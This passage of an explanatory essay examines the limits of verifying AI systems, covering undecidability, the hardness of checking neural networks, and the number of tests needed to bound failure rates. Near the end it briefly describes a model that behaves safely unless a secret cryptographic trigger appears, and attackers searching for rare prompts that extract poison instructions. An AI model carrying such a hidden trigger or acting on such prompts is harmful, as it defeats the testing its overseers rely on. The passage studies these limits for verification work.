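Here AI has brought a theorem-bound limit closer. ZFC can prove the value of BB(5), so the smallest *n* for which it cannot prove BB(*n*) is at least 6, and it is known to be at most 215. Aaronson once conjectured that it was at most 20, and in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* he suggests 7, 8 or 9. theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a 192-state machine found with GPT-6 Astra in November, but that machine concerns New Foundations, a weaker set theory, so it does not lower the ZFC bound. Nobody knows whether Antihydra is beyond ZFC or merely difficult.

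One response is to add axioms. If we believe that ZFC is consistent, we can add this as an axiom and then prove in one line that the 215-state machine never stops. But an algorithm can also list the axioms of the enlarged system, so that system has its own `seek`. Mathematicians have studied much stronger axioms, such as the existence of "subtle cardinals", infinite sets far larger than any that ZFC can prove to exist. ZFC with arbitrarily large subtle cardinals also settles the 215-state machine, but it can't settle a known machine with 493 states.

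People also have to take each new axiom on trust. A proof assistant's kernel checks that the steps follow from the axioms, not that the axioms are true. If an added axiom is false, the kernel may approve a false conclusion. If the axiom contradicts the others, every statement has a proof, including the statement that a faulty program is safe. A stronger model could propose new axioms and argue for them persuasively, but its arguments would not be proofs from the old axioms, so people would have to weigh them as they weigh other evidence.

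The Busy Beaver community makes an effort to avoid relying on assumptions that haven't been formally checked. Its proof that one six-state machine never stops originally assumed the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a deep result in number theory, without a formal check. Number theorists had proved the theorem on paper, so the risk was small, but in September 2026 contributors completed a formal proof that doesn't need the theorem.

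This limit seems unlikely to matter for ordinary software. The machines whose behavior is known to be undecidable in ZFC were all built for that purpose, and the proof about the list-copying program needs only elementary arithmetic.

### Could the weights simply store the answers?

A model could perhaps memorise which programs halt. For any fixed program size, this takes surprisingly little space. For example, the 26-bit number 47,176,870 is enough to decide halting for nearly 17 trillion five-state, two-symbol Turing machines started on a blank tape, because any that runs for more than that many steps will never halt.

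The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found an extremely compact way to store the answers for programs of every length. Take a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, and choose a program by flipping a coin for each bit. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that the program stops. A program of length |*p*| has probability 2^(−|*p*|), so

Ω = sum of 2^(−|*p*|) over every program *p* that stops.

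Suppose a toy language has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, of which 0 and 110 stop. Its Ω is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows only the digits 101 can work out which programs stop by running all four in turns and adding up the probabilities of those that have stopped. Once 0 and 110 have stopped, the total is 5/8. If either of the others ever stopped, it would add at least 1/8 and push the total above Ω, so both must run forever.

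In a real language, the same procedure uses the first *n* bits of Ω to decide halting for every program of up to *n* bits. The first thousand bits, which take up 125 bytes, are enough for every program of up to a thousand bits, and a model with billions of parameters can easily store them. A finite model could therefore contain the answers for all programs of a given size.

Using the bits is slow, because the time the total takes to reach the stored value grows faster than any computable function of *n*. If it did not, we could compute a safe waiting time in advance and decide halting without the bits. A table of yes and no answers would be quick to consult, but it would need an entry for every program, and the number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit of length.

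The greater difficulty is obtaining the right bits. Training produces weights from code, data and random choices. Suppose the code is an algorithm and the data come from computable processes. If such a procedure produced the correct bits for every *n*, we could combine it with the method above to decide halting in general, which is impossible. For particular small values of *n*, researchers may still establish the answers by proof, as they did for the five-state machines.

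Chaitin also proved a more exact limit, that a program of *m* bits can output at most the first *m* + *c* bits of Ω, where *c* is a constant that depends only on the language. If we count the training code, the data and the random choices together as one program, running it longer cannot produce more bits than that. Adding data could, but only if the new data already contained the missing information.

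The argument would fail if the data came from a source that no algorithm can imitate and that happened to give correct answers, but nobody knows of such a source. Coin flips are unpredictable, but *n* of them match the first *n* bits of Ω with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If someone offered a device that gave the right answers, we could confirm its claims that certain programs stop, but we would still need proofs for its claims that others never stop.

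### How a weak checker can use a strong prover

A proof-checking kernel could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by applying a few fixed rules many times, but it could not find the proof, which may require ideas that mathematicians have missed for more than a century. Because the kernel rejects invalid steps, a stronger prover can extend what the kernel verifies without anyone having to trust the prover.

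A written proof has to be short enough for the checker to read. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study interactive proofs, in which the checker asks questions, some of them random, and may accept a tiny chance of error. Suppose a prover claims to know how many combinations of *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, make "*x* or *y*" true. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when "*x* or *y*" is true and 0 when it is false, so the answer is its sum over the four combinations, which is 3. A dishonest prover claims the answer is 4, and the checker wants to detect the false claim without computing the whole sum.

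1. The checker asks for the sum over *y* alone, as a formula in *x*. The honest reply is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support the false total, the prover has to send something else, say 2*x* + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 21, so the prover must now defend 21 as the sum over *y* when *x* = 10. The true formula in *y* is 10 − 9*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The prover sends 10 + *y* instead, whose values add up to 21.
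3. The checker picks 7 for *y*. The prover's formula gives 17, but the checker can work out the original formula directly: 10 + 7 − 70 = −53. The prover has lied.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a cheating prover can avoid detection in a given round only if the checker picks that point. With 100 variables, the checker needs about 100 rounds, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to add up. In practice, it does the arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers manageable. An honest prover may have to compute the whole sum, so it needs far more computing power than the checker.

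Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to show that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a checker running in polynomial time can be convinced of every correct "yes" in such a conversation and has only a small chance of accepting a false one. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains many problems with no short written proofs, so conversation and randomness probably extend the checker's reach a good deal. However, the checker's conclusions are then overwhelmingly probable rather than certain.

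All problems in PSPACE are decidable, but "MIP* = RE", a 2020 paper by Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen, shows that interactive proofs can also work for undecidable problems. A polynomial-time checker questions two provers who cannot communicate but share entangled quantum particles, which lets them coordinate their answers in ways that classical physics does not allow. By cross-examining them, the checker can verify the "yes" answers to any semi-decidable question. For example, it can be convinced that a program stops even if the run is too long for it to follow, in time that depends on the length of the program's text rather than the length of the run. The theorem allows the provers unlimited computing power and as much entanglement as they need, which no real pair of AI systems will have. Even such provers could not convince the checker of every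 true claim that a program runs forever, because that would make halting decidable. Similarly, they could prove the presence of any memory error in any program, but could not always prove that a program has none.

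## Finite machines and problems that are decidable but hard

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about them is decidable. This is a common and correct objection to the undecidability argument, but for most machines the obvious way of deciding would take longer than the universe will last.

### Counting the states of a finite machine

A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it takes no input after it starts, each state determines the next, so a machine that returns to an earlier state loops forever. A machine still running after 2ⁿ steps must have returned to an earlier state, so we can decide whether it halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps.

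With 80 bits, a computer that makes 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in two weeks. With 100 bits it would need 40,000 years, and with 300 bits there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has more than 10¹¹ bits. Faster hardware barely helps, because each extra bit doubles the work. A verifier that becomes a billion times faster can handle only 30 more bits.

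*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) adds that checking a finite computer takes a much larger computer, and checking that one takes a larger one still. This overstates the memory needed. The checker only has to hold the machine's current state and a step counter of the same size, which takes roughly twice the machine's memory, so the real obstacle is the time the check takes.

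The number of possible inputs grows in the same way. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

These numbers rule out only exhaustive checking. The list-copying program also accepts more lists than anyone could try, yet it can be proved correct in a paragraph. Showing that *every* method is slow requires a hardness theorem.

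### Would it help to build only systems that halt?

Melo and colleagues accept that no verifier can judge arbitrary AI systems, and conclude that designers should build only systems that are certain to halt. Feed-forward networks always halt because they cannot loop. A language model might never halt, because it keeps producing tokens until it produces one that marks the end. In practice, operators cut it off after a fixed number of tokens. An agent that calls the model in a loop needs another limit, and Melo and colleagues suggest a global step counter that forces the system into a final state. They would limit the number of steps to about 2⁸⁰ and have specialists study each of the final states, perhaps 32 in all.

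They write that a halting guarantee makes alignment and other properties decidable. That needs one more condition, as a variant of the drug-pump program shows:

```
t(n):
    run a on i for at most n steps
    if a has stopped:   output a dose of 50
    otherwise:          output a dose of 0
```

This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if *a* never halts on *i*. A verifier that could determine whether every such program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem. The inputs need a limit as well. A fixed step counter provides one, because a program that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols.

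Melo and colleagues also suggest subtracting a growing penalty for elapsed time from the system's utility function, so that stopping eventually yields more utility than continuing. The counter is more dependable, because the penalty works only if the system pursues that utility function, which people would first have to verify.

A decidable problem can still take too much computation to solve. A network that reads *L* bits has 2^*L* possible inputs, and Melo and colleagues call checking them all intractable. They suggest checking each output instead of the network, as with the small program that blocks large doses. If a judge program rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default. They acknowledge that a halting guarantee doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

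### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and one shipped model

Gumbau Mezquita replies to Melo and colleagues with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with relations between them, such as servers and the connections between them. For any one structure, we can check a statement of first-order logic, such as "every server is connected to another", by going through its objects. Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in *every* finite structure.

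For each program *a*, the proof constructs a statement that describes a complete run of *a* as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The top row must be the starting position, each later row must follow from the one above by the program's instructions, and the program must stop in the last row. If *a* stops after a thousand steps, a grid of about a thousand rows satisfies the statement. If *a* runs forever, no finite grid satisfies it, so its negation holds in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every statement that holds in all finite structures could therefore confirm, for each program that runs forever, that it never stops, which no algorithm can do.

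This is consistent with the claim about a single bounded system, which Gumbau Mezquita accepts. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies to a single method meant to settle any first-order property across structures of every size. A company ships a model with one set of weights, one context length and one number format, so the theorem does not apply to it. If the model runs on a dozen kinds of hardware, there are a dozen structures to check.

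The theorem is more relevant to a claim like "this protocol never deadlocks, however many agents take part". Even there, it rules out only a method that works for all such claims, and engineers can still prove particular ones.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks the universal guarantee is necessary because a system that modifies itself could turn into any of these finite configurations. But if its designers cap the size of its successors, the number of possible successors is finite again, and the developer could try to check each one before it runs. (A separate theorem of Gumbau Mezquita's about self-modification relies on Rice's theorem instead.)

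Gumbau Mezquita also argues that even a single finite system can be too hard to check, and gives chess as an example. Perfect play is decidable because chess has a finite number of positions, but there are about 10⁴⁴ of them, too many for anyone to search. However, complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem, so it doesn't apply to a single board size such as 8 × 8. A program that instantly prints the correct result of perfect play exists, since it only has to print "White wins", "Black wins" or "draw". We just don't know which of the three programs it is. For the same reason, hardness theorems can't prove that one shipped model is hard to check. They apply to methods meant for models of every size, so they only give a reason to expect difficulty with a particular large model.

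### Why a fixed network can be hard to check

The standard hardness result for neural networks comes from a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues, which both Agarwal and Großmann cite. The paper considers ReLU networks, whose neurons compute ReLU(*v*), which is *v* if *v* is positive and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether such a network can violate a simple linear property is NP-complete.

Encoding a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in a network shows why. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*", and the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.

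1. For the clause above, the network computes 1 − ReLU(*y* − *x* − *z*). This equals 0 when *x* = 0, *y* = 1 and *z* = 0, which is the only way to make the clause false. For every other choice of zeros and ones, it equals 1.
2. To discourage inputs like 0.5, the network also computes *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each variable. This penalty is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
3. The output is the sum of the clause values minus the penalties.

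For a puzzle with *m* clauses, the output can reach *m* only if every clause is true and every input is 0 or 1. So the property "the output always stays below *m*" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses needs only 1,500 ReLUs. A verifier that was fast for all ReLU networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

If the network violates the property, a single bad input proves it, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP. Confirming that no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is in the class coNP.

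Transformers, the networks behind language models, can be much harder to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies an idealised kind in which each position in the text attends to exactly one other position. It proves that deciding whether any input makes such a transformer answer "yes" is EXPSPACE-complete, and therefore intractable even if P = NP.

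The proof uses very long inputs made of numbered cells. The transformer can look back at the previous cell to check that the numbers rise by one, and at the most recent earlier cell with the same number to check that each row of cells follows correctly from the row before. A small transformer can therefore check the transcript of an enormous computation. Its size grows only polynomially in *n*, but the shortest input it accepts can have 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, which is a 309-digit number for *n* = 10.

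A deployed language model never receives such inputs, because its context window has a fixed length. Agarwal accepts that models with fixed windows and finite precision fall under the NP-hardness result, not undecidability. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters and so may be easier to verify.

### The hardest networks and the ones people use

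NP-completeness describes the worst case, meaning the hardest networks of each size. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, yet solvers routinely settle industrial formulas with millions of variables, while failing on some with fewer than a thousand.

Network verifiers exploit a similar difference. Once we know which ReLUs are active (passing their input on) and which are inactive (giving 0), the network is a linear function and easy to check. With *k* neurons there are up to 2^*k* patterns, but many never occur. Suppose the input *x* lies between 0 and 1 and the neurons are ReLU(*x* + 1), ReLU(*x* − 2) and ReLU(*x* − 0.5). The first is always active, the second is always inactive, and only the third can be either, so a verifier has two cases to check instead of eight. Verifiers calculate the range of each neuron's input layer by layer, much as the range analyser does for ordinary programs, and split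 into cases only where the range doesn't settle whether a neuron is active.

Katz and colleagues presented a solver, Reluplex, in the same paper as their hardness proof. They used it to prove properties of drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, even though 2³⁰⁰ patterns are far too many to check separately. Agarwal lists Reluplex and a later solver, Marabou, as exact methods that can take exponential time. Another tool, α-β-CROWN, propagates ranges through the network. Agarwal describes it as sound and fast, but able to certify behaviour only over limited regions of input.

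An annual contest compares how fast these tools are and how well they scale. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers run every tool on the same kind of cloud hardware, with networks and specifications in standard formats. A typical question in this field is whether any slight change to a particular photograph could change its label. That is much narrower than asking whether a model behaves well on every photograph, and it comes with a precise specification. Bergsträßer and colleagues see substantial practical progress on feed-forward networks, but say that transformers "remain largely out of reach".

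### AI refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Checking networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, but this doesn't establish how hard 3-SAT is. If P = NP, both problems have polynomial-time algorithms. Until October 2026, many researchers relied on a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Decades of work have lowered the base from 2, and the lecture slides *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) give 1.3280ⁿ as the fastest known time for algorithms that make no random choices. Algorithms that do make them are slightly faster. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Formally, their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(ε*n*)) time. Researchers have used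 ETH to derive hundreds of results about how slow algorithms for other problems must be.

OpenAI announced an AI-made refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted another. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called it the week's big news on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. The following month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary refutation, according to the reference list of *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026).

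The new algorithms take 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) time. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which ETH ruled out. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where the square root comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the puzzle into a large sum over *K* nodes, where every pair of nodes shares a string of bits and each node has a table of numbers. Brute force tries every combination of shared bits. The algorithm instead rewrites the sum as a combination of easier sums, merges groups of nodes and repeats. Each round squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and, in the version Majdoddin analyses, divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Squaring *K* doubles log *K*, so the exponent per shared bit shrinks in proportion to 1/√log *K*.

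Logarithms grow so slowly that this helps only for extremely large puzzles. The table below sets the hidden constant in the new running time to 1 and uses base-2 logarithms, which makes the algorithm look much faster than it is.

| Number of variables, *n* | Trying every assignment | Time in the 2019 slides | New algorithm, with constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁴¹ | 2¹⁰⁶ |
| 1,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2⁴⁰⁹ | 2¹⁰⁵¹ |
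| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^409,000 | 2^967,000 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2ⁿ | 2^(0.41*n*) | 2^(0.32*n*) |

So for a puzzle with a thousand variables, the new formula gives a longer time than brute force. Majdoddin works out the constants and estimates that, even after several improvements, Anthropic's algorithm first beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT at around 2^(8.6 billion) variables. For counting the solutions of puzzles with only one clause per variable, it first does so at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody could write down a puzzle of either size. Majdoddin also shows, under a simplified model of running time, that algorithms of the same general design cannot beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

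### What the refutation leaves in place

P versus NP is still open, because the new running time is far from polynomial. The undecidability theorems are also unaffected, because they don't depend on any conjecture.

Most results that relied on ETH need only small changes. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to a weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. For 3-SAT, it amounts to saying that no algorithm runs in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict this. Where ETH implied that a problem needs time exponential in *n*, the older conjecture implies that it needs more than 2^(*n*^0.99). Brunner and colleagues contrast these small changes with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

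The refutation doesn't automatically give faster algorithms for other hard problems either. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), some standard graph problems do gain subexponential algorithms. But when a solution has to be connected, the natural translation into 3-SAT uses about *n* log *n* variables, which is too many for the new bounds to give subexponential time. A similar problem could arise in network verification, because a formula for a network's arithmetic needs variables for the bits of each intermediate value and so has many more variables than the network has neurons. An algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables may therefore not be faster than one that splits cases neuron by neuron.

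Still, the episode shows the risk of treating a conjecture as a permanent limit. An argument that verification must take exponential time because of ETH would have seemed reasonable in September 2026 and failed in October. Gumbau Mezquita's paper has a similar weakness. It states that some safety specifications have no subexponential verification procedure if P ≠ PSPACE, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Ruling out all subexponential procedures requires a stronger assumption of the same kind as ETH.

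### Do systems outgrow their verifiers?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verification falls further behind as AI improves. More capable systems can do more damage, so society tolerates fewer failures, while the work needed to check for failures grows exponentially. To show why tolerances shrink, Yao describes a system that makes a thousand decisions a second. If it fails once in a billion decisions, it fails about every 11.6 days.

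The argument about computational difficulty starts from expressiveness. An architecture has expressiveness *m* if, for any *m* inputs and any pattern of yes and no answers to them, some choice of weights produces that pattern. Yao proves that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete by turning a logical formula into a system that is safe only if the formula is always true. The result is correct, and the proof uses essentially the same idea as encoding a 3-SAT problem in a network.

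It does not follow that every more capable system is harder to check. An architecture's expressiveness describes what its weights could make it do. If we set all the weights of a trillion-parameter network to zero, the architecture is as expressive as before, but the network gives the same output for every input, and one run is enough to check it. Trained networks are nothing like this and may well get harder to check as they grow, but the theorem does not show that they do. coNP-completeness also does not imply that checking takes exponential time, even if P ≠ NP.

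Yao extends the result to systems that may fail occasionally, but the argument contains an error. The hardness applies when the tolerated error rate is below a threshold of roughly 2^(−*m*), up to a constant in the exponent, so the threshold shrinks as *m* grows. Yao writes that a tolerance of one in a billion is below the threshold for any sufficiently complex system. But one in a billion is about 2⁻³⁰, so if the constant is 1, it is below the threshold only while *m* is less than about 30. For *m* = 1,000, the theorem covers only tolerances below about one in 10³⁰¹. Society's tolerance would have to fall exponentially with *m* to stay below the threshold, and Yao shows only that it tends towards zero.

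Yao's best reply is that a low average error rate gives little assurance when a capable system or an attacker searches for the rare inputs that cause disaster. That is a good reason to require safety on every input. However, the "worst case" in a complexity theorem is the network that is hardest to verify, not the worst input to a given network. For example, one can require a drug pump to be safe for every patient without assuming that its software is as hard to verify as any program its memory could hold.

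Worst-case networks matter more if someone builds them deliberately. Yao describes a system that behaves safely unless it receives an input tied to a secret cryptographic key. Finding that input could be as hard as breaking the cryptography, in which case a larger verifier would help little. The argument requires the cryptography to be secure, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Bergsträßer and colleagues provide better evidence than Yao's for a general link between expressive power and difficulty. They compare several ways of describing the same sets of texts. For finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed list of states, one can check in polynomial time whether a description accepts anything. The same question is PSPACE-complete for formulas of linear temporal logic and EXPSPACE-complete for the transformers they study. The more compact descriptions are harder to check. However,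 the comparison covers whole classes and again concerns the hardest members of each.

With known methods, exact verification does seem likely to fall behind as models grow. If the verifier has to split *k* undecided neurons into cases, the work can grow as 2^*k*, in which case doubling its computing power lets it handle only one more undecided neuron. A new model may have millions more neurons. More computing power alone cannot make up for that, but better range calculations can leave fewer neurons undecided, and developers can train networks to be easier to verify. Whether these methods are enough depends on how *k* grows from one generation of trained models to the next, which has to be measured.

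## What a finite number of tests can show

Exact verification of large models is so slow that developers mostly test them instead. Tests can support a claim about how often a system fails, but they cannot show that it never fails. The strength of the claim about frequency depends on how many tests developers run and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### How many tests rule out a failure rate

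Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw *n* inputs independently from that same population. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a system this bad to get through with probability at most δ:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, gives

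*n* ≈ ln(1/δ) / *p*

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so testers need about 3/*p* tests without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level takes fairly few extra tests, but dividing the target failure rate *p* by ten multiplies the number of tests by ten. A single failure also raises the number required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. The tests have to be independent. If someone writes 300 scenarios and rewords each a hundred times, the result may be worth much closer to 300 tests than to 30,000.

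"95% confidence" means that a system with failure rate *p* or higher would pass every test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that has passed has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below *p*. Better analysis of the results cannot reduce the number of tests needed, because a bad system that happens to pass them all produces the same results as a perfect one.

### Aircraft software and the million-year test

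Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Observing one failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

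Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over five fixes. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The second was to run the tests faster than real time. This helps with slow systems, but a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity. Testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

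In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how far a good record should reassure someone about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely, then after *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system runs another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). So a thousand hours of success give only an even chance of a thousand more. To claim a one-in-a-billion risk for the next hour, the observer needs about a billion hours of success, or good reasons for confidence from outside the tests.

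### A better model still needs the same number of tests

Suppose a developer must rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 and runs 30,000 tests. The chance of passing them all depends on the model's true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 30,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in a million | 97% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.7% |

Greater capability can therefore make a model much more likely to pass, but it doesn't change the figure of 30,000, which depends only on the threshold and the confidence level. The tests also barely distinguish a model that fails once in a million uses from one that fails once in ten million, since both will probably pass.

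Background knowledge can make a pass more informative. If half of all such models fail once in 10,000 uses and the others once in a million, a model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being bad. If only one model in a hundred is bad, that chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. But someone has to justify that figure of one in a hundred, and the record of older models may not apply to a new one trained differently.

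Cheap computation helps more directly, because it allows more tests. A large developer can easily run three million automated tests. However, the tolerable failure rate tends to fall as use grows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day.

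Fewer than one expected failure in *N* uses requires a failure rate below 1/*N*. To show this, the developer has to run about 3*N* tests, three times the number of uses it wants to cover. Cheaper computation lowers the cost of both testing and ordinary use but doesn't change this ratio.

The problem of judging outputs, which Butler and Finelli raised, is less severe now that a language model can grade millions of answers. But graders make mistakes. If a grader misses half of all failures at random, the developer needs twice as many tests. If it consistently misses one kind of failure, more tests will not reveal that kind. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, three million tests produce 300 alarms for people to investigate.

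### Does the model know when it is wrong?

People could check far fewer answers if a model reliably reported its own doubts. This requires the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies how many answers an auditor must mark as right or wrong to measure calibration, and argues that the task gets harder as models improve.

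The quantity Wang wants to estimate is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A common method is to sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the two within each bin. Wide bins can hide gaps that cancel out. Narrow bins contain few answers, so luck alone creates gaps. With *m* marked answers and an error rate of ε, the best compromise leaves an uncertainty of about

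(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3)

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the gap can change as confidence changes. Wang proves that no method which takes answers as they come can do better in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Because of the cube root, an auditor who wants to halve the uncertainty needs eight times as many marked answers.

Wang's claim that "better models are harder to audit" depends on demanding a precision that matches the error rate. The uncertainty given by the formula shrinks as errors become rarer, but more slowly than the error rate does. With 10,000 answers and *L* = 1, the uncertainty is about 2 percentage points for a model that is wrong 10% of the time. For a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time, it is about 0.5 points, nearly five times the error rate. Reducing it to the size of the error rate takes on the order of *L*/ε² answers. Detecting a gap that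 large takes only about 1/ε answers, but with many fewer than that, no method works, because the auditor will probably not see a single error. This is essentially the same limit as the one on ruling out a failure rate.

Wang's experiments give weaker support than the proofs. They cover six language models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was wrong 16% of the time. By the formula, the smallest detectable calibration gap for this test is 0.026, about four times the 0.006 that Wang gives for accuracy. The model's measured calibration error was 0.118, so the test was easily large enough to detect it. The lowest error rate in the detailed results is 3.9%, so the experiments provide little evidence about models that almost never fail. The results also show Llama 4 Maverick getting all 701 of its WinoGrande questions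 wrong. Guessing would get about half of these two-option questions right, so the scoring probably malfunctioned.

The paper also overstates how much of the ranking of models is noise. It dismisses 77% of the comparisons between three models on individual MMLU subjects by holding differences in accuracy to the stricter limit for calibration. In professional law, for example, Wang compares the largest difference, 4 points, with a limit of 17.5 points, although the paper's own formula for accuracy gives about 2. Wang does use the accuracy formula in a separate comparison of published scores, and finds that GPQA Diamond, with only 198 questions, could not separate any of the three pairs of models compared on it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were 5.7 points apart.

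Another of Wang's theorems concerns auditors who never see the correct answers. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two worlds but be right much more often in one of them. An auditor who sees only the questions and the model's output must reach the same verdict in both worlds, and so can be badly wrong in at least one. Wang applies this to a language model J that judges other models, "regardless of J's capability".

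That conclusion goes too far for questions the judge can answer itself. A judge that can multiply 17 by 24 does not need anyone to tell it that the answer is 408. The theorem covers this case only by allowing for worlds in which 17 × 24 is something else. A more capable judge can therefore provide correct answers to more questions. The theorem matters for questions that neither the judge nor anyone else has a way to answer.

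Auditors can also reduce the uncertainty by choosing which answers to mark. In Wang's active method, an auditor first marks some answers at evenly spaced levels of confidence, then focuses on the levels where the model is clearly overconfident or underconfident. This lowers the uncertainty to about √(ε/*m*), which no longer depends on *L*. For *m* = 10,000, ε = 0.16 and *L* = 2.5, the formulas give 0.034 for the passive method and 0.004 for the active one. On MMLU, with 2,000 marked answers, the active method's errors were between 0.008 and 0.009 for all three models tested, close to the predicted value.

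This large saving makes audits practical that would otherwise need far too many marked answers. But setting √(ε/*m*) equal to ε gives *m* = 1/ε. The active method removes the need for extra marked answers to measure calibration, but the auditor still needs the basic number required to find rare errors, because each marked answer provides limited information however cleverly it is chosen.

### When tests differ from real use

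All of these numbers hold only if the tests come from the same population as the inputs in real use. The list-copying program would pass three billion tests on short lists, but if one user in a thousand has a list of more than 65,535 items, its true failure rate is one in a thousand. In general, if a share *q* of real use involves inputs of a kind the tests leave out, no number of these tests can guarantee an overall failure rate below *q*.

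Populations also change. People find new uses for a model, and the facts it learned in training go out of date. Wang suggests treating audits as expiring. If the calibration error can drift by 0.01 a month and people can tolerate a change of 0.02, they need to repeat the audit every two months. But the rate of drift is an assumption until someone measures it.

Attackers cause a more serious problem because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal how to produce a poison, an attacker who finds it can reuse it and publish it. Random tests are as poor at finding such prompts as they were at finding the FFmpeg bug. Agarwal's statistical argument against certifying alignment also starts from untested inputs.

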